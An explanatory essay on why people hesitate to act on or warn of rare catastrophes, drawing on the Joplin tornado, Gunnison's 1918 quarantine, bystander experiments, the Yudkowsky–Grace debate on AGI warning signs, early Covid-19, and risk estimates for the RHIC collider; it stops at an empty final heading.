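# Judging and warning of rare catastrophes when false alarms are punished and correct warnings go unrewarded

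## Why warnings of rare disasters cost the person who gives them

Some disasters are unlikely in any given year but would do enormous harm. Severe pandemics and nuclear war are standard examples, and accidents with advanced AI are a newer one. A few such disasters have never happened. People who notice signs of one have to decide what to do while the signs are still ambiguous, but their neighbours, employers and readers judge the decision once the outcome is known. An early warning therefore tends to hurt the person who gives it, even when the danger was real. Social psychologists, decision theorists, forecasters and economists have each studied part of the reason.

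Suppose a family can see smoke from a wildfire some miles away. The forecast is unclear, and no official has told anyone to leave. Leaving now means cancelling work, taking the children out of school, rearranging a custody hand-off and paying for a hotel. Staying requires nothing of them today. Ulrik Horn describes the four possible outcomes of this choice in *The Hidden Asymmetry in Personal Preparedness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

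### The four outcomes

If the family leaves and the fire breaks containment, they get out before the traffic builds up. If they leave and the wind shifts, they have gone to the same trouble and expense, and people around them hint that they overreacted. If they stay and the wind shifts, they shut the windows against a little smoke and the decision feels right. If they stay and the fire spreads faster than forecast, the evacuation order reaches them when the smoke is thick and the roads are already full. On the morning of the decision, the signs look nearly the same in all four cases.

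| Choice and outcome | Who pays | Who gains | How it looks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act early, disaster comes | Whoever acted, in money, time and some ridicule beforehand | Whoever acted, and anyone who followed | Foresight, provided that others nearby came off worse |
| Act early, no disaster | Whoever acted, in money and reputation | Nobody, if no disaster was coming (false alarm); everyone at risk, if the precaution stopped it (averted disaster) | Overreaction, in both cases |
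| Wait, disaster comes (missed alarm) | Everyone in its path, including people who had no say | Nobody | Bad luck, or a failure that many people share |
| Wait, no disaster | Nobody | Those who waited, who saved the cost | Good sense |

A false alarm is a warning or precaution against a disaster that would not have happened anyway. A missed alarm is a disaster that comes without a warning, or after a warning that nobody acted on. An averted disaster is one that would have happened without the precautions. Bystanders see the same thing in an averted disaster as in a false alarm, because in both cases people went to a lot of trouble and nothing happened. Many people remember the computer repairs before the year 2000 that way.

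In the wildfire case, the same family bears the burden of leaving and gets the benefit. A person who warns others is in a worse position. A doctor who persuades a town to close its schools takes the blame alone if no epidemic arrives. If one does arrive and the closure works, the people it saved don't know they would have fallen ill, so they can't thank the doctor. When everyone waits and disaster strikes, they share the blame, and each person may receive little of it.

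### Waiting: Joplin, 2011

Joplin is a city of about 50,000 people in southwestern Missouri. The tornado that crossed it on Sunday 22 May 2011 killed 161 people and injured more than 1,000, the worst toll from a single American tornado since official records began in 1950. These figures come from the final report of the federal standards institute NIST, *Technical Investigation of the May 22, 2011, Tornado in Joplin, Missouri* (Kuligowski, Lombardo and colleagues, 2014). Much of what we know about how residents reacted comes from the National Weather Service's *NWS Central Region Service Assessment* (2011), for which a team interviewed survivors in Joplin about two weeks after the tornado.

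Joplin had more notice than most cities. At 5:11 p.m. the local emergency manager sounded the sirens for three minutes, after reports of funnel clouds to the west and an official warning about a storm that touched the northeastern part of the city. That storm never produced a tornado. At 5:17 the National Weather Service issued a warning for a different storm that covered all of Joplin. Local officials did not sound the sirens then, because they had already used them once and hesitated to do it again. The tornado touched down southwest of the city at 5:34, and the sirens sounded again at 5:38, as the tornado was entering the city.

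Most of the residents in the survey looked for confirmation before taking shelter, rather than acting on the first alert. One man heard the siren while driving to dinner and was convinced that the threat was real when he found the restaurant closed. He then drove to another restaurant nearby, which was open as usual, and ordered a meal. Another man went out on his porch with his family and smoked a cigar because it looked like a regular thunderstorm. The tornado destroyed their house as they reached the top of the basement stairs. If the storm had missed Joplin, the restaurant that closed would have lost its Sunday trade for nothing, and staying open would have looked like the sensible decision.

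Kuligowski (2020), in *Field Research to Application*, used interviews with survivors to model how people decide whether to shelter from a tornado. Most of those responsible for their own safety had concluded at some point before it hit that they did not need to take shelter. The majority moved only when they saw or heard the danger themselves.

Joplin residents had reasons not to be alarmed by a tornado warning. Kuligowski and colleagues found that 14 of the 18 official warnings for the city between 2005 and 2011 had no confirmed tornado. Even a confirmed tornado in the warning area usually misses any particular house. Residents also relied on the city's history. Only one tornado rated EF-2 or higher, on a damage scale from 0 to 5, had hit Joplin from 1950 through 2010, and many believed the local landscape protected the city. But there had been 182 tornadoes of that strength within 80 miles.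 A base rate is how often a kind of event happens in a set of comparable cases, so it depends heavily on which cases are counted, and residents had used the small, reassuring set from Joplin alone.

Residents also remembered more warnings than there had been. They told interviewers that they heard sirens all the time, and one said the sound meant only "a little more water in the gutter". The sirens had sounded for actual warnings at most once a year since 2007, though the weekly one-minute tests may have contributed to the impression.

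Joplin is good evidence of how people wait before taking shelter, though the harm caused by waiting is less certain. The National Weather Service could not establish how many of the dead had failed to take shelter, or whether a faster response would have saved them. Some 82 per cent of Joplin's homes had no basement, and the city had no public shelters. However, Kuligowski and colleagues found no deaths in demolished detached homes where people had gone down to a basement, and found deaths among people caught outdoors, in vehicles or on their way to a safer part of a building.

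### Acting early: Gunnison, 1918

Gunnison, a mountain town in Colorado, had 1,329 inhabitants, and its county had 5,590. In *A Historical Assessment of Nonpharmaceutical Disease Containment Strategies*, Markel, Stern and colleagues (2006) used newspapers and archives to reconstruct what happened there during the influenza pandemic. The disease reached Colorado around 20 September 1918. The county closed its schools on 8 October, when there were only a few doubtful cases in the area. Ten days later, the editor of the *Gunnison News-Champion* was still telling readers that nothing could prevent them from catching the disease, and that the measures would at best keep everyone from falling ill at the same time.

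The county physician, F. P. Hanson, disagreed, and on 31 October he sealed off the county. Barricades went up on the main highways, and anyone who got off a train had to spend two days in quarantine. A state senator who arrived that morning was detained with the other passengers. Within three hours the officials had to release them all, because Hanson's authority did not extend to the incorporated towns, including Gunnison. The passengers then quarantined themselves at home. The next day local officials gave another doctor, J. W. Rockefeller, authority over the whole county. Two motorists from Nebraska went to jail for trying to get around a barricade.

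By late December the quarantine period had grown from two days to five, people were restless, and pupils risked losing an entire school year. Officials decided to reopen the grammar schools on 6 January. Rockefeller, who believed that a divided policy was bound to fail, resigned in protest. According to the historians, the town had had no influenza cases by then. The town's health officer then changed his mind and forbade the reopening, and the schools stayed shut until 20 January. The county lifted the last of the quarantine on 5 February 1919.

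During that time the county had two cases and one death, a 25-year-old woman who had met her infected sister at the station. Silverton, a mining town in the same part of the state, had reported 31 deaths by the second week of October. Nearby Montrose reopened its schools on 2 December, had 26 new cases by the 5th, and closed the schools again.

Markel and colleagues call even Gunnison, where one would most expect early action to have proved itself, only a "provisional" escape community. They cannot tell how much it owed to the quarantine and how much to thin settlement, luck or the virus's tendency to skip some places. Other towns in the region also banned gatherings and isolated the sick, but they still suffered. One piece of evidence for the quarantine is that influenza arrived in March 1919, weeks after it ended, and the county had at least 140 cases and five deaths. In *Nonpharmaceutical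 Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic* (2006), the journal version of their work, they judged the case for such measures strongest at the naval station on Yerba Buena Island in San Francisco Bay, and possibly at Gunnison.

Mare Island, a navy yard some 35 miles from Yerba Buena, is close to a control group for it. Yerba Buena's commandant sealed the island, with about 6,000 people on it, on 23 September 1918, and it had its first influenza case on 6 December, two weeks after he reopened it. Medical officers at Mare Island had dismissed a general quarantine as "impracticable and valueless", and an epidemic began there on 5 October. But Mare Island was a working shipyard whose civilian staff went home at night, and the Navy kept sending it recruits over the doctors' objections, so the two places differed in much more than the decision to quarantine.

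People in Gunnison could at least see what they had escaped, because they read about Montrose every week, and they seem to have been proud of their record. Without that comparison, the barricades and empty classrooms would have looked like a county doctor's folly. People appear to get credit for averting a disaster only when somebody nearby failed to avert it, and if a danger struck everywhere at once, there would be nobody nearby to compare with.

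### "I waited and it was fine"

Horn argues that people learn from ordinary life to wait. In 2009 some officials compared the early figures for H1N1 influenza with those of 1918, and most people in rich countries read the headlines, changed nothing and came to no harm. The same happened with SARS and Ebola for people outside the affected regions, and with several nuclear crises. People also put off backups and visits to the doctor, usually without harm. Horn estimates that over a lifetime people gather thousands of memories of "I waited and it was fine", while few can recall acting early and being glad of it, or waiting and bitterly regretting it. Stories about people who prepared and looked foolish also encourage people to wait.

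This could happen even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose each alarm has a one in a hundred chance of being followed by a real disaster. Someone who ignores twenty such alarms has a chance of 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, of never meeting a disaster. By the twenty-first alarm, about four in five such people would have found that waiting worked every time, but they would have learned little except that the chance of disaster is not large.

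One reader of the essay objected that people are right to learn to wait after false alarms, since each one is evidence that the signal is noisy. This is correct about probability but leaves out the size of the harm. The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the loss if it happens, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a house worth $300,000 is an expected loss of $3,000. The family near the wildfire has to weigh that figure, and the risk to their lives, against the expense and trouble of leaving. They can learn the one-in-a-hundred chance from twenty false alarms, but not how much they would lose in a fire. Horn replied along similar lines that tolerating many false alarms can be the best policy, and that the worry is that people slide from "signals are noisy" to "waiting is usually safe".

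All this is an intuition that nobody has measured. Horn acknowledges this, calling the essay weak evidence about when to act and making no claim about how common the bias is. Horn is 80 to 90 per cent confident that the asymmetry exists to a meaningful degree for many people. The examples came from a shallow search of 50 to 100 historical cases, and Horn chose Joplin because it fits the argument well.

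### Three questions that people run together

Anyone who sees smoke or hears a siren has to judge how likely the danger is, whether to act on it, and whether to warn other people. The answers to these questions can differ. A family can think a fire will probably miss them and still be right to leave. Someone else can fill a cellar with food but never mention it to the neighbours, because the food costs only money, while a false alarm could damage his reputation. The man in Joplin who went out to dinner had already decided that the threat was real, but when he found the restaurant operating as usual, he thought the danger was lower, although the storm was no further away. If he had still believed in the threat, he would have had to choose between leaving quietly and telling a restaurant full of strangers to take cover.

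## Telling fear of embarrassment apart from doubt about the danger

The man in Joplin who felt safer once he found a restaurant open was treating other people's behavior as evidence that he was safe. That can be sensible, because the staff might have heard a better forecast. But they might also have been looking to their customers for reassurance. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when each person hides a worry and takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well. People in that position have trouble telling whether they hesitate because they doubt the danger or because they fear looking silly.

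### The smoke-filled room

In the classic experiment on this, Latané and Darley (1968), *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill in a questionnaire in a room and then fed white smoke into it through a vent. Some students sat alone, some sat with two actors told to stay calm, and the rest sat in groups of three in which nobody knew the smoke was staged.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
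|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| One student with two passive actors | 10% of students |
| Three students, none of them actors | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had behaved like a student alone, at least one of them would have reported the smoke in 1 − 0.25³, or 98 per cent, of the groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if students alone reported smoke only half the time, five or more of the eight groups would stay silent only about once in 800 tries. The students who didn't report the smoke stayed in the room even when it made them cough.

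Students in groups also took longer to notice the smoke. The median time to notice it was under five seconds for students alone and 20 seconds for the first person to notice in a group. Latané and Darley thought this was because people look around freely when they are alone but avoid doing so among strangers, so as not to stare.

Afterwards, the silent students all said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many had thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought it was smog meant to simulate a city, and two students from different groups thought it was a truth gas that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all of them said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room.

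Latané and Darley concluded that being with other people had changed how the students interpreted the smoke. On this account, the students really believed it was steam and were not hiding a fear of fire. That makes embarrassment hard to detect by introspection, because a student who wondered "am I just afraid of looking foolish?" could have honestly answered that there was no fire to report.

Embarrassment cannot fully explain why bystanders do nothing, either. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, participants heard someone in another room having what sounded like a severe epileptic fit. Some believed that nobody else could hear it, and others believed that four more people were listening. Those who thought they were alone were much more likely to help, and on average they reacted in less than a third of the time. The participants couldn't see one another, so calm faces couldn't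 mislead them and nobody could watch them make a fuss. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will act first and take on the burden. *Bystander Apathy*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, lists this and pluralistic ignorance as the two main reasons why bystanders do nothing.

### Why people leave for an alarm but not for smoke

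In 2017 Yudkowsky used the smoke-filled room experiment to explain why so few people were working on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He argued that smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, and he could not remember leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. Yet people who would hesitate over the smoke leave when the alarm sounds. If doubt about the fire were holding them back, they should hesitate even more over the alarm.

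He concluded that people misread their own feelings. They think they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really worried that the others see things differently and will think them foolish. An alarm removes that worry by creating common knowledge. Everybody hears it, knows that the others hear it, and knows that the others know this too, so nobody loses face by leaving.

He argued that AGI will never have such an alarm. There will be signs, but people will be able to dispute every one. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Leading researchers had written that they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it with their current tools, or once their own work stopped feeling difficult. By then AGI would be nearly finished. Anyone who waits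 to worry until it is respectable will therefore be too late to do much.

Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment for people who feel too uncertain to act. Someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a certain number of years, and this estimate seems too uncertain to act on. They then imagine that everybody else on Earth also puts the chance at 50 per cent and agrees on what to do about it. If acting now feels much easier, uncertainty about AGI was not what stopped them. The experiment is a good way to notice fear of embarrassment, but a plan that everybody supports is also often more likely to work, which is a good reason to find it easier to support.

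### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher who has surveyed machine-learning experts about the risks of AI, agrees that fear of judgement slows people down, but she thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about fire alarms because people ignore them too. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. The professor in the film told Grace that the participants were genuine, though the team never wrote up the results. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited where they were, some increasingly nervous, until a person in a vest told them to go. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Grace quotes an evacuation expert who says that diners who had paid for their meals could see the smoke and hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish eating. She isn't sure how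 well the evidence supports that explanation.

Grace suspects that when alarms do work, they work mostly for more mundane reasons. They wake people up, reach people in parts of the building where there is no smoke yet, and make an unbearable noise. In a school or a dormitory, staying inside means a quarrel with whoever is in charge, so even people who are not frightened have a reason to leave. An alarm also gives people a reason to act other than their own sense of smell. Grace can look for a fire at home without seeming odd when an alarm goes off, but not when she merely thinks she smells smoke. If these explanations are right, Yudkowsky's puzzle is weaker evidence than it looks, since people may leave when an alarm sounds even if they were not embarrassed to react to the smoke.

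Grace's larger disagreement is about what happens without an alarm. In her experience, concern usually builds gradually. Somebody casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, somebody else sniffs and wonders if it's smoke, and a third person gets up to look. She thinks public concern about new dangers grows in much the same way. A few researchers worried that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, others investigated, and in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported their concern. Several countries then banned the chemicals. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, also began with a handful of people and grew despite opposition from other scientists until it led to the Asilomar conference.

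Concern grew in all of these examples. When people joke about a worry and then drop it, no conference follows, so nobody can count how often that happens. Grace describes one such moment. She was standing in a city square with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. They looked around, joked about bombs and changed the subject, while Grace went on worrying and quietly searched for news on her phone. She thinks the jokes were a way of testing the mood, and that when others joked back, the people who had been a little worried became less so. Their reassurance came from each other's reactions, since none of them had any information about the bang.

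Grace also doubts that the smoke experiment reveals a bias. Three people who each doubt that the smoke is dangerous have more evidence between them than one person who doubts it, so a group may be right to do less. Perhaps people overreact when alone, and being in a group corrects this. The experiment involved no danger, so the groups underreacted only if the smoke really fooled them into thinking there was some.

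If there is a bias, it may have little to do with fear. Grace thinks it would be just as hard to walk out of the room if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window, and she lists many other acts that feel similar, such as correcting a professor's equation or wearing a cape in public. Getting up in front of a group can look like a bid to lead it, and it is painful when nobody follows. To tell these explanations apart, she suggests imagining that you leave the room while remarking that you are an unreasonably cautious person. The remark should make leaving harder if the trouble is shame about fear, but easier if the trouble is seeming to give the others orders. Grace finds that it makes leaving feel easier. Nobody appears to have run this as an experiment.

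Yudkowsky wants people to act on the warning signs they already see, since they will never feel surer than they do now. Grace wants them to keep reading the evidence and adjust for a probable bias towards calm, and she warns against rushing to act merely because no alarm is coming. Neither can say how large that adjustment should be.

Some of what Yudkowsky expected has since happened. He predicted that in the last years before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about how dangerous they are, so these abilities did not serve as an alarm. But far more people worry openly about AI than did in 2017, which fits Grace's view that concern builds over time.

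### What happens when the danger is plain

Later research has confirmed that people help less when others are present, though the effect is smaller than the smoke-filled room experiment might suggest. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others lowered helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If readiness to help follows a bell curve, a typical person with others present is about as ready to help as someone at the 36th percentile of people who are alone.

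The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous. Fischer and colleagues' explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, become more agitated, and so are more likely to help. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew one another, and when they were ordinary participants rather than actors told to do nothing. The 10 per cent figure from 1968 was therefore measured in the kind of company that holds people back most.

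Experimenters can't put people in real danger, so other researchers have studied street camera footage. *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?* (2022) covers 80 recorded conflicts. Bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene when there was danger than when there was none, but no more likely when the danger was high than when it was low. Intervention apparently depended on whether they could see any danger.

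In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander helped in 90.9 per cent of them, for instance by pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by a factor of about 1.1. This is compatible with the older finding that individuals are less likely to help when others are present. With about 16 bystanders, the average in the study, somebody would step in about 91 per cent of the time even if each had only a 14 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others.

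In the smoke-filled room, though, the chance that anyone reported the smoke was half as high with three students present as with one. Most early signs of a rare disaster are more like the smoke, which could have been steam, than like a street fight, which is obvious. The comparison is loose, because the people in the street were helping a stranger and risked a punch, whereas someone who warns of a pandemic risks ridicule. Still, it suggests that the presence of other people does the most harm in the early stage, when a warning would be most useful.

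### Early 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic offered a test outside the laboratory. In *Seeing the Smoke*, Falkovich (2020) argued that most people need social approval before they will prepare for a pandemic, even one they have read about in the news. He told readers that they now had permission to prepare, and that they should stock up on food, soap and medicine and decide in advance what would make them stay at home. He published the essay on his blog on 27 February and on LessWrong the next day. Many LessWrong members call themselves rationalists because they try to notice and correct errors in their own thinking, and Falkovich thought Covid-19 would show how well they did it.

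Whether they were early is a matter of dates.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–26 January | A Morning Consult poll finds 37% of Americans very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States |
| 2 February | The *New York Times* reports that, according to experts, the outbreak looks increasingly like a pandemic |
| 13 February | The news site Vox runs a story that, as Falkovich describes it, mocks people in Silicon Valley for worrying |
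| 17 February | Falkovich decides to sell a tenth of his shares and starts buying respirators and beans |
| 25 February | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warns that disruption to daily life may be severe, and San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to store food and medicine |
| 27–28 February | *Seeing the Smoke* appears |
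| 11 March | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic |

Many rationalists later took pride in having seen the pandemic coming. People posting on LessWrong became really worried only in the second half of February, after some North American shops had already sold out of masks, and critics have used dates like these to call the rationalists' foresight a myth. A LessWrong user called DirectedEvolution went through the *New York Times* for that month and concluded, in a review posted under Falkovich's essay, that the essay was roughly in step with the paper's coverage the week it appeared. The reviewer thought the essay was mainly valuable as a message to Falkovich's own group. Readers of the *Times* also had to find the few articles that mattered. Of the 85 articles it ran on the virus in the first week of February, the reviewer thought two were important in hindsight.

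The community's defenders have some evidence too. The same reviewer credits Falkovich with selling shares before most of the crash, in which the American market lost about a third of its value. An early post on a neighbouring forum put the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year above 2 per cent. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, said that rationalist writers had convinced him the country needed a different policy, although this is better evidence of whom he was reading than of who was first. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, said in April 2020 that many people in the overlapping effective altruism movement had been comfortably ahead of most non-experts, but that the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of the movement's discussions. Some rationalists were earlier than most people, but the community as a whole was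 not earlier than the experts or the better newspaper reports.

It is also unclear how much of the delay came from embarrassment, because Falkovich's own account gives a different reason. He believed that share prices reflect what investors know, and when he saw that prices had barely moved, he took a long time to trust his own judgement over theirs. A reader in Australia wrote that he had assumed he needn't worry if investors weren't worried, and that the essay first made him take the virus seriously. Both had been deferring to people they thought knew better, which is one of the explanations Grace offers for the smoke experiment. One commenter, however, expected embarrassment without doubting what to do, writing that some basic preparation was obviously correct but that Falkovich would very probably look foolish for it in six months.

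### Checking one's own hesitation

The students who thought they were seeing steam might have detected their embarrassment by imagining different people around them, or actually joining different people, and checking whether they still thought it was steam. They could not have detected it by asking themselves whether they felt embarrassed.

**What would I think if I were alone?** Suppose someone in late February 2020 is wondering whether to buy a month's worth of food. She can ask herself whether she would buy it if nobody would ever find out. If she would, the cost is acceptable to her and only worry about what others would think is stopping her. But imagining herself alone also removes whatever the other people know, so she should find out why they are calm.

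Other people's calm can be much stronger evidence of safety if they have checked for danger. Suppose you see smoke and think there is a 10 per cent chance of fire, but your two companions look calm. Suppose each has gone to check separately, and that people who check stay calm 90 per cent of the time when there is no fire and 30 per cent of the time when there is. Each calm companion then cuts the odds of fire to a third of what they were. Together they cut the odds from 1:9 to 1:81, which is a chance of about 1.2 per cent. If your companions haven't checked and would look calm either way, the chance is still 10 per cent. Asking whether they went to look may tell you which estimate to use.

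People can tell fear of embarrassment apart from doubt about the danger by asking themselves what they would tell one friend in private. Someone who jokes about a danger at dinner but admits on the way home to being worried was hiding that worry from the other guests. Telling one person risks little embarrassment, and the friend may know something useful. For example, Grace's boyfriend once asked her at three in the morning whether she could smell smoke. She had already searched the house and found that people on Twitter could smell it too, so it was probably a large fire far away, and he went back to bed. A friend who reads the same websites and has the same worries is less useful, since he will probably agree for the same reasons.

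**What trigger did I set in advance?** Grace and Falkovich recommend deciding beforehand which events would make you act. When one of them happens, you can then notice if you are demanding more evidence than you had planned to. The trigger also has to leave enough time to act. On 25 February 2020, LessWrong members discussed when a training organisation in the San Francisco area should cancel its workshops. The top answer, based on the CDC's guidance, was to wait until officials had confirmed that the virus was spreading in the country and had begun announcing measures such as school closures. That trigger is clear, but by the time it was met, almost everyone else would be cancelling too.

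**Would my own circle reward alarm instead?** Grace points out that many people loudly voice fears on very little evidence. Concern about a danger can come to signal loyalty to one political side, so that people who share it win approval from their friends and are mocked only by people whose opinion doesn't matter to them. She saw this happen with climate change and Covid-19. When she asked her Twitter followers whether they more often felt pressure against taking precautions or pressure to take them, most said pressure against, but a fair number said pressure to take them. Hearing friends repeat a fear can also make the danger seem likelier than it is (an availability cascade). Someone in such a circle should ask whether they would be embarrassed to say "I don't think this is a big problem". If so, their alarm needs as much checking as other people's calm. This applies to a LessWrong reader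 who stocked up after reading Falkovich, because by then the people around him admired preparing.

Grace adds that embarrassment is sometimes a sign that you are doing something embarrassing. Learning that embarrassment held you back explains why you hesitated, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. Some of the students who sat in the smoke in 1968 had correctly concluded that it was part of an experiment.

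## Estimating the chance of a disaster that has never been seen

Forecasters usually start by counting how often something has happened, but with a disaster that has never happened they have nothing to count. They can still learn from how long the world has gone without it, from similar events, and from the steps that would have to lead up to it. They also have to allow for mistakes in their own reasoning, which matter most when the estimated chance is smallest.

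Physicists faced this problem in 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. The collider would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Johnson (2009) recounts that a reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary atoms. A strangelet with a negative charge could pull in atomic nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek thought such a disaster "not plausible", but the press reported it, and Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a report.

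### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a chemical plant has run for 50 years without a major accident. If the chance of an accident is p each year, the chance of 50 accident-free years in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 5.8 per cent. A plant that dangerous would still get through 50 years one time in twenty, so at the 95 per cent level the record rules out only yearly risks above roughly 6 per cent. Dividing three by the number of accident-free years gives nearly the same answer. Ruling out a yearly risk above one in a million would therefore take about three million accident-free years.

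The 6 per cent is an upper limit, and the real risk could be far lower or even zero. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), a physicist's critique of the RHIC safety case, suggests that anyone who has only an upper limit should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high. The limit holds only if the clean years resemble the year to come, which they don't if the plant doubled its output last month.

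Some disasters leave nobody behind to record them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that something could be sterilising a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, and every surviving observer would still find their own planet intact. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies the same reasoning to giant volcanic eruptions. In an invented example, 100 of 200 planets suffer such an eruption, and intelligent life later appears on all 100 quiet planets but on only 10 of the others. If the inhabitants estimated the chance of an eruption from the 110 inhabited planets alone, they would get about 9 per cent, although the true chance was 50 per cent.

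Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence without this bias. The other planets of the solar system have lasted 4.6 billion years, and people on Earth could have lived to notice if one had been destroyed. This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, a speculative collapse of empty space into a more stable state, because it would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming. For vacuum decay, they used the date Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years.

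In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that this argument contains a fundamental error. If disasters hit planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so when it formed is not evidence about the rate. The argument works only for disasters that would also have stopped the planet from forming. Vacuum decay would have done so, unlike asteroids or strangelets, so the limit still seems to hold for vacuum decay, the only one of these dangers for which it was needed.

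### Choosing what to compare it with

The people of Joplin judged their risk from the tornadoes that had hit Joplin, though a larger area would have given them many more to consider. Every base rate involves a similar choice of which events to count. Suppose a city planner in 2019 wanted to estimate the yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills a million people. Influenza had caused three since 1900, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, or about 2.5 per cent a year. Coronaviruses had caused none. A planner worried about a new coronavirus could have defended either comparison, but the narrower one would have been falsely reassuring. Even the coronavirus record alone, 120 years without a pandemic of that size, was consistent with a yearly risk of up to 2.5 per cent.

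Brookhaven's physicists faced an extreme form of this problem. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for some five billion years without turning it into strange matter. The limit this puts on the risk depends on which of those collisions resemble the ones inside RHIC. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, including Wilczek, calculated the limit under four different assumptions about which ones do.

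| Collisions on the Moon that count as similar | Highest chance of a dangerous strangelet over RHIC's ten-year life |
|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 in 100 billion |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold hitting iron, at the older energy | 2 in a million |
| Iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit |

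Every row uses the same evidence, the Moon's survival. The limits differ by a factor of billions because very heavy, very fast cosmic rays are rare, so a closer match to RHIC leaves fewer collisions to count. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row most seriously because theory and earlier experiments suggested that strangelets, if they exist, form more easily at low energies. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the evidence from the Moon depend on the theory it was supposed to check. The limits are also looser than they look. Kent pointed out in a 2015 note that a risk at the stated limit would have left the Moon a 37 per cent chance of surviving. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the limits would be about three times higher.

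In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, three theorists at the European laboratory CERN, argued that the Moon was the wrong comparison. A cosmic ray hits a Moon that is standing still, so any strangelet would fly on at nearly the speed of light and probably break up, whereas two beams that meet head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest. They therefore counted collisions between pairs of cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would have ended up in newly forming stars and destroyed them, and astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years. From this they derived an upper limit of 2 in a billion on the chance of disaster per year of running RHIC. This comparison also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted only a fraction of a second could do its damage at RHIC but would decay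 in space long before it reached a star.

### Breaking the danger into stages

When comparison fails, people often list everything that would have to go wrong and multiply the chances. Jaffe and colleagues named four conditions for a strangelet disaster: strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last long enough to matter, a collision must be able to make one, and the stable form must have a negative charge. They considered each condition unlikely, for separate reasons.

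Multiplying the chances of each stage is correct only if each chance assumes that the earlier stages hold. If someone gives each of the four conditions a chance of one in 100 and multiplies them as if they were unrelated, the answer is one in 100 million. But suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance that physicists have badly misunderstood strange matter, in which case each condition is as likely as not. That possibility alone contributes 1/1,000 × 1/16, or about one in 16,000, which is some 6,000 times the first answer. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. Jaffe and colleagues argued that several independent theoretical arguments would all have to fail at once, while acknowledging that physicists' ability to calculate with the underlying theory was imperfect. Kent lists two further stages, in which the strangelet survives being slowed down and then starts to grow,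 and remarks that these would be plausible if the earlier ones were true. Someone who called them unlikely too would be counting the same doubt twice.

A long list of stages can also make almost anything look improbable. Ten stages with a generous 80 per cent chance each give an overall chance of 11 per cent, while the same danger described in two stages of 80 per cent each gives 64 per cent. A list also covers only one route to disaster, so the chances of the other routes have to be added.

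The same arithmetic weakens long arguments for safety. Dar and colleagues needed around 30 steps to reach their limit of 2 in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times that limit.

### When the reassuring argument is wrong

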